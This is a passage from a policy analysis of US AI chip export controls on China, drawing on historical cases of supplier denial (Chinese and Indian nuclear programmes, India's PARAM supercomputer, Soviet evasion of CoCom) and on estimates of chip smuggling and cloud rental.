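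The controls probably reduce China's total computing power this decade, because they keep out more than Huawei can replace. It is much harder to judge whether they also bring forward the date when China no longer needs foreign suppliers. Chinese companies are investing more because of the controls, but they also have to develop machines and memory that they could otherwise have bought.

### What would show that denial had stopped working

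The end of China's chip shortage would be a better sign that denial had stopped working than a high domestic share of the Chinese market. Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly all of that market while denial still kept the country's companies short of chips. If the shortage ended, Huawei would cut its prices, fill orders promptly and export large numbers of chips, without extra imports. Falling prices alone would not be enough evidence, because they could also follow a collapse in demand for AI.

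For someone who wants the largest possible American lead, denial would be failing if Chinese output rose as a share of American output for several years in a row. Huawei reaching a twentieth of Nvidia's output with only Chinese HBM before the end of 2028 would be outside Epoch AI's range of estimates. Earlier signs would probably include CXMT using 100,000 wafers a month for HBM well before the end of 2028, SMIC printing much denser transistors, or Huawei selling stacked Ascend chips in large numbers before 2030.

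The share matters much less to someone who worries about a particular dangerous model. The clearest sign of failure would be a Chinese laboratory training a model close to the best American ones entirely on chips with Chinese processors and Chinese HBM. A similar model trained on Nvidia's chips would show that Chinese laboratories were still getting foreign chips, not that China could do without them.

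Supplier denial can still delay the models that need the most computing. It cannot keep China below a limit like the one in the MIRI draft, because Huawei already makes enough chips to exceed it. If Washington wants a limit that low to apply in China, it needs Beijing to agree.

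## What happened to weapons programmes after suppliers withdrew

Critics of the chip controls often predict that China will learn to make the technology itself, as other countries did when foreigners stopped supplying them. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, draws this lesson mainly from India, which developed its own nuclear, space and computing industries under foreign restrictions. Goswami expects China to make chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030. James Lewis, in *H200*, points to Turkey, which built its own drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones.

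A country's success after a cut-off does not prove that the cut-off caused it. The country may already have received the hardest parts, or it might have succeeded sooner with continued help. China's and India's nuclear programmes and India's first supercomputers allow a closer test, because historians know fairly well what each country had received before its suppliers withdrew.

### China after the Soviet withdrawal

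Soviet nuclear aid to China began in 1954 with peaceful research. Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to argue that Nikita Khrushchev offered it because he wanted Mao Zedong's support in a power struggle in Moscow. He needed that support again in 1957, and on 15 October that year the two governments signed an agreement that covered weapons. The Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles.

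Over the next two years, Soviet engineers helped China finish a research reactor and a particle accelerator near Beijing. Trains brought R-2 missiles, an improved version of the German V-2, with 103 specialists to teach Chinese soldiers to use them. The Institute of Physics had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team arrived in May 1957 and about 6,000 when the team's leader left in November 1959. A former Chinese vice minister counted more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, while the figure in Russian sources is 640.

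Moscow also limited what it shared. Its lecturers could explain only the Soviet bomb design of 1951, and China did not get the technology for the diffusion barrier, the porous membrane that separates uranium isotopes in an enrichment plant. Nie Rongzhen, who led the Chinese weapons programme, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy their "third line or outdated equipment".

The relationship soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Taiwanese-held islands without consulting Moscow. China then stalled over handing the Soviets an unexploded American missile they wanted to study. Khrushchev in turn delayed sending the model bomb, which by one Russian account sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. In its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959), dated 20 June, the Soviet Central Committee withheld the bomb, citing the arms talks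 in Geneva. The Soviet leaders proposed to reconsider in two years and said the wait would not hurt China, because it still needed at least that long to produce material for a bomb.

The Soviet Union recalled its nuclear experts from China in the summer of 1960. All had left by 23 August, taking important blueprints, although some left documents with their Chinese colleagues. Of the 30 nuclear industrial projects in the Soviet agreements, only nine were complete that September. Another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers had to finish the enrichment plant at Lanzhou after the Soviet installation team left, and they had to solve most of the design and production problems at the plant that made reactor fuel. They often had to start projects over.

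Prime Minister Zhou Enlai had already told the nuclear ministry in July 1959 to rely on its own efforts and plan on taking eight years to build a bomb. The Chinese named the project 596 after June 1959, the date of the Soviet letter. They tested their first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, fifteen months after Khrushchev declined to discuss joint action against the programme with the Americans. They tested their first hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

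The Soviet withdrawal probably delayed China's first nuclear test by a year or two. The Soviet agreements had set 1959 or 1960 for completing the industrial projects, and the Soviet leaders' letter implied that China could have bomb material from about mid-1961. China might therefore have tested a bomb in 1962 or 1963 if the help had continued, though projects of this kind usually run late. China took seven years from the 1957 agreement to its first test. By Shen and Xia's figures, the United States and the Soviet Union had needed five to seven years to turn peaceful atomic research into a weapon.

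Historians disagree about whether the Soviet cut-off helped China's programme. Hecker (2026) argues that the split with Moscow put the programme on a successful path that it would probably not have found with continued Soviet help. Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet agreements. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, takes a position between these two. According to a summary in Publishers Weekly, it describes the Soviet role as critical at the start but says the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help.

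The hydrogen bomb best supports Hecker's argument, because Moscow had not shared anything so advanced, while the first bomb better supports Shen and Xia's. China had also wanted self-reliance before the cut-off forced it to be independent, though the cut-off may have strengthened that resolve. In October 1956 Nie told his missile specialists that they would go ahead with or without Soviet aid.

The Soviet withdrawal did put a heavy burden on China. Zhou told the ministry to cut back other programmes and called on every sector of the economy to support the bomb, though the country was poor and entering a famine. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called Moscow's refusal to provide the model bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop China and left the Soviet Union without leverage.

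Even a small arsenal was enough to make China a nuclear power, though it did not put China level with the superpowers. China's first bomb came 19 years after the American one, and its arsenal stayed small for decades. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) argues that the arsenal stayed small because the gap with the superpowers seemed impossible to close, and not because of Mao's belief that nuclear weapons were of little use in war, which is a common explanation.

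### India after the 1974 test

India also received years of help before its suppliers withdrew. In 1955 Britain helped it build a small reactor, and Canada agreed to supply a much larger research reactor, later known as CIRUS. The United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001). Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so India did not need to enrich any. Such a reactor also produces plutonium that a country can use in a bomb.

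Canada asked for little more than a promise of peaceful use. *CANDU or CANDon't* (Bratt 1998) explains that Canada badly wanted a first foreign customer to prove its reactor technology, and hoped to keep India from turning to the Soviet Union. Canada later sold India two power reactors for a site in Rajasthan, under contracts with stricter safeguards that still had large gaps. Canadian officials later admitted, "We knew that reactor was naked", but said that their commercial colleagues feared losing the sale.

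On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful explosion. About 75 scientists and engineers had developed it, using a simpler version of the Nagasaki bomb's design (Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*).

Canada cut off nearly all nuclear assistance four days after India's test. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, this halted work on the second Rajasthan reactor and a heavy-water plant at Kota. Canada formally ended the relationship in May 1976, after talks on stronger safeguards failed. Washington reacted more mildly at first. Henry Kissinger avoided criticising India in public, but the shock of the test soon led him to organise the London supplier talks. Sarkar (2018) judges in *Whack-A-Mole* that Washington only partly succeeded in restraining French and West German exports in the following years.

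The cut-off did considerable damage to India's power programme. The first Rajasthan reactor took ten years from order to operation. The second took 15, coming on line in 1981, so the cut-off may have delayed it by about five years. Heavy water was a lasting problem because most Indian reactors needed it. According to a 1986 article in Foreign Policy, it was also still as essential to an Indian bomb as it had been in 1974.

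India also remained dependent on Canada. Canadian nuclear companies quietly resumed some cooperation in 1989 through a group of utilities that owned Canadian-designed reactors, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation*. The researcher David Martin thinks that without this cooperation India would probably have had to close both Rajasthan reactors.

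The American cut-off was slower and less complete. India's American-built power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, ran on enriched uranium from the United States. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act, which made exports depend on the buyer opening its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India refused. The Carter administration held up two Indian fuel requests, one made in September 1978 and the other a year later, while it tried to negotiate.

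Jimmy Carter then approved both, telling Congress on 19 June 1980 that withholding the nearly 40 tonnes of fuel would harm American non-proliferation aims (ThePrint). An official gave a more practical reason in The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), saying that Washington wanted closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran. The Americans also looked for another supplier to take over the contract, and settled on France because they did not want it to go to Moscow (*Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*). French fuel arrived in May 1983. Tarapur therefore kept running because India changed suppliers with American help, so the case is little evidence about self-reliance.

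India did not test again until May 1998, but supplier denial does not explain all of the 24-year gap. George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), the best-known history of the programme, describes decades of deliberate restraint. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of the book, the main influences on Indian policy had been present since the programme began. Perkovich also stresses the ambitions of India's weapons scientists. In a passage quoted in Frontline's *Pokhran*, he writes that their influence peaked again between 1995 and 1998, and that the hydrogen bomb they tested had "no articulated strategic or doctrinal necessity". Outside analysts doubted that the device had worked as well as India said. Even if it had, India tested it 46 years after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb.

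India still obtained some equipment and material from abroad in those years. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks arms exports, lists flash X-ray machines from Sweden and 95 kilograms of beryllium from a West German company, both useful for designing or making bombs.

Canada and the United States could withhold fuel and parts, but they could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010. The cut-offs hurt India's nuclear power industry more than its weapons programme, because a bomb programme could manage with one research reactor, while the power industry needed a steady supply of uranium, heavy water and better designs. The Tribune describes Indian nuclear power as held back for decades by a lack of fuel and technology.

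The restrictions ended because the United States changed its policy toward India. In July 2005 George W. Bush promised to seek changes in the American laws that blocked full nuclear cooperation. Perkovich (2005) writes in *Faulty Promises* that the United States wanted other countries to accept India as a responsible nuclear power even though India would not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection. India put its civilian reactors under inspection but not its military ones.

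Denial did not keep India from the bomb, and Goswami treats the American agreement of 2008 as an admission that it had failed. But India had spent years negotiating for the right to import, and it later arranged to buy uranium from Canada again. It would have had less reason to do this if it had become self-sufficient.

### India's PARAM supercomputer

India's first supercomputers are a closer comparison with AI chips, because the United States restricted computing power itself. In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy machines from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon. The same machines could help design nuclear weapons, and some American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union.

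The United States refused to sell India one model of Cray supercomputer but sold it a lesser one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India asked for a two-processor XMP-24 and in October 1987 settled for the single-processor XMP-14, which the United States had never before sold to a developing country. The sale came with strict conditions, and Indian engineers complained that they could not use the machine for work on combat aircraft and missiles. Indian accounts usually begin with the refusal. Kuvelkar (2019), in *C-DAC's PARAM*, says that India set up its Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) when America denied it a Cray for weather forecasting.

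India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer. Patnaik writes in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* that the major motive was the delays over the Cray, together with confidence in Indian scientists. C-DAC started in August 1988 with about $12 million for three years. Its engineers connected many small, cheap processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time, instead of copying Cray's very fast ones. They showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full 256-processor machine, called PARAM (Sanskrit for "supreme"), in August 1991, on time and within budget.

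Each processor could in theory do 4.25 million operations a second, so 256 of them could do about a billion. On real problems PARAM did 100 to 200 million, or 10 to 20 percent of that. Programmers also had to adapt their software to it.

India built its PARAM supercomputers with foreign processors. The first PARAM used transputers, chips from the British company Inmos that were outside the American embargo, according to Geospatial World. These proved too slow, and the biggest improvement came when C-DAC switched to a processor it was able to buy from the American company Intel. A PARAM with 16 of the Intel chips could do about as much useful work as the earlier machine with 256 transputers.

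Meanwhile, a second Cray sale collapsed. Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the Bush administration argued for two years over how to keep India from using it for weapons, and India pulled out in December 1992. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that the computer was in a Wisconsin factory, where Cray was using it to test spare parts because nobody wanted 11-year-old technology. The latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as that Cray, presumably in theoretical speed, but far less powerful than Cray's best. The PARAM cost $350,000, and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany had each bought one.

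Both sides thought PARAM proved them right. Cray's director of international trade told Auerbach that the American government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, said the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine. He argued that nobody should sell someone an assault rifle just because they can make a pistol.

Milhollin had a point about quality. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, but India's main nuclear weapons laboratory, which had its own home-built supercomputers, was planning to buy a Cray. Its computer chief said the Indian machines would need modification for some high-speed work (Martin and Raghuram 1996, *Fray over Cray*). A former C-DAC engineer who had moved to Cray's parent company compared PARAM to a prototype and the Cray to a product. C-DAC's director answered that PARAM had met its targets on a weather program written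 for a Cray.

Of the three cases, PARAM is nevertheless the clearest example of a restriction leading a country to build something it might otherwise have bought. India built it in about three years at little cost. But the restriction covered complete supercomputers, and India could still buy processors abroad. The current controls on China cover processors, memory and the machines that make them, so Chinese engineers cannot legally do the same with the best foreign chips. India did not become a leading maker of supercomputers. Goswami reports that the national programme India began in 2015 has installed 37 supercomputers, with about half their content made in India, and that one ranked 75th in the world.

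### Programmes that denial slowed or stopped

India and China are large countries with many scientists, and both had generous help before it stopped. Anyone who studies only countries that got the bomb will naturally conclude that denial does not work. Several others tried and did not succeed:

- South Korea agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, then gave it up in 1976 under American pressure.
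- Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada in 1969, of much the same kind as CIRUS. The United States repeatedly stopped its work on plutonium and in 1988 made it shut the reactor down.
- Libya bought enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, never got it working on a useful scale, and gave up its programme in 2003.

Taiwan is especially useful to compare with India because both started with a similar reactor from the same supplier. Taiwan depended on American protection against China, so Washington could threaten to withdraw far more than nuclear equipment. South Korea was in the same position. These cases show that denial can work when the supplier is also the protector, but China does not depend on American protection.

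Denial does not look easy even across a broader set of cases. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary examines American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan in the 1970s and considers optimism about those efforts misplaced. France stopped supplying Pakistan's plutonium plant in 1978, but by then Khan had brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan enriched uranium instead.

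James Lewis thinks export controls mostly fail, but he names one partial success that may be a better parallel for chips than any reactor. The United States kept other countries from learning how to make certain parts of military jet engines by controlling the know-how as well as the product. A foreign engineer can take an engine apart and still not know how to make thousands more that work reliably, and chipmakers have the same problem.

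Today's China looks well placed, judging by the conditions that helped the Chinese and Indian weapons programmes. It has a large technical workforce and a government determined to succeed, and it bought foreign chips and machines for years before the controls. Its history gives little reason to think denial will make it give up, but the nuclear cases are a poor guide to how close it can get to the leaders.

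### Why AI chips differ from bombs

A bomb needs a fixed amount of material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A reactor like CIRUS makes roughly one gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so at 40 megawatts, running 60 percent of the time, it could make nearly nine kilograms in a year. Once India had enough for one device, American progress in bomb design did not make that device less explosive, and even a 1945 design would still have alarmed the world in 1974.

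AI chips, like earlier supercomputers, lose their value much faster. Cray could not sell one of its machines three years after building it. A country also needs a great many AI chips. A weapons laboratory can assemble a few bombs by hand at almost any cost, but a chip factory that ruins most of what it makes cannot meet demand. Huawei's output of more than a million chips this year is still far below Nvidia's.

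A delay therefore has different consequences for bombs and for AI. If a bomb programme finishes two years late, the country gets its bomb two years late. But if the computing used for leading AI models keeps growing at McGuire's estimate of 4.2 times a year, a country that stays two years behind the leader will have only about an eighteenth as much computing (4.2 × 4.2 ≈ 18), even though its own computing is growing just as fast.

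Goswami draws the opposite conclusion from the speed of change, arguing that denial worked better for nuclear technology because it changed slowly, whereas computing technology spreads within a few years and controls on it soon go out of date. American experience in the 1990s supports this. A study cited by GAO (1998), the US Congress's audit office, concluded that computers below a certain speed had become so widespread that controlling them effectively was too expensive. Washington had to keep raising the speed above which controls applied.

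Both arguments can be right. Fast progress makes older levels of computing power easy to get, which helps a country with one specific goal, such as designing a warhead or training a model with a known dangerous ability. Such a goal resembles building a bomb because the computing it needs does not rise when somebody else builds a larger data centre. But a country that wants to match the best AI in the world has to catch up with companies that are still improving theirs, and neither China's bomb nor India's shows that a country can do this after its suppliers withdraw.

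## How the Soviet Union got round Western controls, and whether China can

The Soviet Union spent decades trying to keep up with Western electronics companies as they kept improving. CoCom's members withheld their best computers and chipmaking equipment. Soviet agencies obtained much of it anyway, but Soviet electronics stayed years behind. Critics of today's chip controls tend to cite the smuggling and supporters tend to cite the lag, but the implications of either for China depend on why the Soviet Union fell behind.

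### How the Soviet Union acquired Western technology

The fullest public account of how the Soviet Union got round Western controls is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew partly on stolen KGB records. It describes two Soviet programmes, one to acquire samples and documents and one to acquire equipment in bulk.

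The Military-Industrial Commission, a committee of the heads of the Soviet defence ministries, ran the first. Weapons designers in 12 industries told it what they wanted, such as a blueprint, a research report or a single machine to take apart. The commission turned these requests into a list, set a price limit for each item and gave most of the work to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) and the East European intelligence services. The ministries later reported how useful each item had been.

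In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors filled about a third of them. It budgeted half a billion roubles a year, worth roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents. Soviet engineers used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve military equipment. They estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them five years of work on a radar.

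Much of this could be obtained without spying, since about 90 percent of the documents were unclassified and many came from scientific conferences or American government databases. But the Soviet intelligence services supplied about 90 percent of what Moscow considered most valuable.

The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the second programme, which equipped whole production lines. They used front companies, false customers and traders in third countries who passed the goods on. American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part. The Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, and perhaps as many as 100 million finished circuits a year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that this equipment was mainly responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10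 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985.

The KGB's technology unit, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad in a branch called Line X. Western governments learned how effective Line X was from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what it brought home and who volunteered to spy for France under the codename Farewell. Weiss writes in *Duping the Soviets* that Vetrov supplied 4,000 KGB documents and the names of more than 200 Line X officers. The documents showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requests. The share in the Pentagon's report is only one-third, perhaps because the Pentagon included requests to every agency and counted as met only those filled within a year.

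NATO governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. The CIA also used Line X's list of wanted technology to secretly supply it with faulty computer chips, turbines and factory plans. Weiss says the sabotage did great damage, though he had proposed it himself while working for the National Security Council.

### Copying IBM and Intel

Soviet engineers modelled Ryad, their main family of large computers, on IBM's 360 and 370 series. Wrubel (1989) writes in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that the Agat, a Soviet personal computer, was a copy of the Apple II. In the mid-1970s the ministry responsible for Ryad was still asking the KGB for documents on particular IBM 370 models and for information about IBM's next projects. Soviet engineers also copied chips, including Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and used its American part number in the name of their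 version.

Copying saved Soviet engineers a great deal of design work, but they could start only after the original existed. By the time they had built a factory to make the copy, Western companies had usually moved on to newer designs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing steps. The Office thought the gap in microelectronics might therefore widen again.

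### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools. Noisy propellers make submarines easier to track, so the Soviet navy wanted machines that could cut smoother ones. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB approached a small Japanese trading company, which then approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba.

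In a deal dated April 1981, Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could control nine axes of movement at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines that could control three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for civilian use. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computer controls and told its own government something similar. The equipment went to a shipyard in Leningrad. In 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor, Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller machines and called them drilling machines.

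The United States took years to find out about the sale. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, dates the first intelligence to the first half of 1986. Japan repeatedly denied the sale and admitted it only in mid-1987, six years after the deal. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of exporting parts and software for the machines. Prosecutors could not charge them with exporting the machines because the three-year time limit had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

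Nobody knows how much harm the sale did. King's College London gives estimates of $1 billion to $100 billion for the cost to the US Navy. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, traces a $30 billion figure mainly to the claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet. Some who publicised the damage had other aims. The CIA officer recalls that Pentagon officials used the intelligence to seek more money for submarines, and that some members of Congress used it to stir up anger at Japan over trade.

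The Soviet Union may already have had machines like those Toshiba Machine sold it. Toshiba said so in its defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, and French firms had sold the Soviets comparable equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after hearing about the French sales. Each undetected breach gave other companies reason to think that only those obeying the rules were losing business.

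### Why the Soviet Union still fell behind

The usual view is that the Soviet Union could obtain technology but not absorb it. Absorbing a machine means running it well, making copies, improving the design and spreading it to other factories. Soviet managers had little reason to try, because they were rewarded for meeting production quotas, and a factory that stopped to install a new process might miss its quota. Secrecy and poor links between industries also kept new methods from spreading.

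Soviet agencies competed for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries often outbid each other, which left some users short of machines that others had bought.

The best evidence for the absorption argument is that the Soviet Union failed to use technology that Western companies sold it legally, a failure that CoCom cannot explain. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Merton cites a 1975 survey which found that many of them stood idle years later, while 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. The economist Philip Hanson found that imported chemical plants left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on further imports. Managers at one plant were given an instruction to open a valve, and they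 made their British suppliers rewrite it until it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

The controls may still have had some effect. Hanson himself thought that CoCom had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay progress. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging his own programme. In 1986 the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one, but called export controls only "possibly" a factor.

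The CIA's estimate of the gap is about twice the Pentagon's from a year earlier. Weiss quotes an even larger one, 15 years, from Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser. The estimates may cover different things, since the Soviet military had first claim on good engineers and equipment and probably trailed by less than civilian industry. The Pentagon also wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress how much the Soviets had gained.

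The controls and the Soviet Union's difficulty absorbing foreign technology probably made each other's effects worse. A buyer who smuggles a machine usually has to do without the maker's training, spare parts and repairs, so a ban can help even when the machine gets through. Kongsberg's customers in Leningrad did get support. Specialists installed their computers, and the deal included five years of service.

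Soviet engineers did much better when they were building something for one narrow military purpose, such as a radar or a quieter propeller. They did worst at building a computer industry that could improve without copying the next Western model. It is unclear whether Chinese companies would have the same trouble.

### Three lessons from CoCom

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, draws three lessons from CoCom, all discouraging for today's controls.

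The first is that control lists grow, which makes them harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to ignore them. Lind and Mastanduno say this happens because civilian and military technology overlap, governments use export bans to punish rivals for unrelated actions, and politicians gain by calling the existing list too short. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still trying to control personal computers that people could buy almost anywhere. CoCom never had the staff to handle a growing list. Wrubel puts its permanent secretariat at about a dozen people, with a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

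The chip controls have grown since 2022, and a former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping them narrow was a daily battle. But growth has not always weakened the controls. In 2023, for example, BIS closed a loophole by dropping the connection-speed test. A longer list weakens enforcement mainly when the new items matter little or when other countries also sell them.

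Their second lesson is that some technology gets past export controls, and that China will make better use of it than the Soviet Union did. Chinese companies took foreign solar panel and battery technology, improved on it and now supply about 80 percent of world exports of solar cells and of lithium-ion batteries. They also compete abroad, so they have to learn from demanding customers, which Soviet factories never had to do.

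Solar panels and batteries are imperfect evidence, because China built those industries with open access to foreign money and expertise. Chipmaking is a harder test, and China's record there is mixed. SMIC has used older lithography machines to make 7 and 5 nanometre chips, which are more advanced than many people expected, but it gets fewer working chips than TSMC and still trails it. Galeev and Sastry also see some Soviet-style waste in how Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips. They note that Beijing is trying to fix this, and that China can recruit engineers from ASML and TSMC, whereas the Soviet Union had very little access to foreign experts.

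The third lesson is that controls set allies against each other. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts. At the time, CoCom's members all feared the Soviet army and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Dutch and the Germans do not expect to fight it.

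Lind and Mastanduno conclude that cooperation will be harder this time. But the foreign direct product rule now gives the United States more power to compel it. One former official told them that the Netherlands agreed to restrict its exports only "under significant duress". Such pressure can become less effective over time. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites, foreign companies designed out American parts, and the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. McGuire thinks chipmakers cannot do the same, and that is probably true for the next few years.

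### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, the low end about a fifth, and the high end more than half.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or are unaccounted for, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal, by the amount each might sell. This gave a median of about 700,000.

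The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found somewhere between 10 and 80 percent of it, with 25 percent as the median, a figure it bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the known total:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents. They explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China.
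- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting chips, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

Other estimates are similar. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a very wide range, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

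Trade records give a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may have held ordinary processors, and some may belong to cases Epoch AI had already counted. Even so, such a large gap in Malaysia's records alone suggests that the low end of the range is too low.

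### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without bringing them into China. It can rent them in a foreign data centre, send its data there and download the finished model. The Soviet Union had no comparable option. Renting was generally legal until the American rule of November 2026.

Estimates of how much compute China rents are little more than guesses. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million H100-equivalents and do not publish how much of it Chinese customers use. The upper bound is almost certainly far too high, and ChinaTalk puts all the compute China can access, at home and abroad, at no more than 4.8 million. But even the lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

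ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses this computing unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Once they do, renting should be much easier to control than smuggling. The chips stay in a building outside China, and their owner, which wants to keep its American supplier, can cut a customer off in minutes. A smuggled chip keeps working for years after officials discover the smuggling. But a customer that finishes training a model before the owner cuts it off keeps the model.

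### Whether smuggling can keep China at the frontier

China may do better than the Soviet Union if its engineers can get more out of each smuggled machine or chip. Each leak would then do more harm to the United States. Private brokers also run most of the Chinese trade for profit, without a central office like the Military-Industrial Commission. In 2024 The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. No single broker knows enough to expose the whole market in the way that one defector could expose most of Line X.

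The argument that China cannot do the same rests on quantity. Eight milling machines could cut propellers for a large part of a fleet for many years. A developer training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, and faster ones a few years later. Many of the smuggled orders that reporters have described were for 200 or 300 chips, enough to run models or do useful experiments but not to train a frontier model.

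Soviet buyers may have obtained 100 million circuits a year, so large quantities alone do not stop smuggling. But those were small, fairly ordinary parts from many suppliers. Nvidia's best chips come from one company in expensive servers, so diverting tens of thousands of them leaves gaps in someone's accounts. That is how investigators noticed the Megaspeed and Malaysian discrepancies, but only after the goods had moved, just as the CIA learned of the Toshiba machines after the Soviets had installed them.

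Faster chips also help smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips smuggled into China rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the newer chips were Blackwells.

Tripling is still slower than the growth in computing used for leading models, which McGuire puts at 4.2 times a year. To keep pace from a base of 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, smugglers would have to bring in about 2 million in 2026 and 8.5 million in 2027. The 2027 figure equals roughly 3.4 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, 12 times as many chips as they moved in 2025, though they would need fewer if they could get a faster chip. A trade that large would be very hard to hide, and that many chips would be hard to buy. All the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China through 2025 have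 about as much computing power as Nvidia will produce in ten days of 2026.

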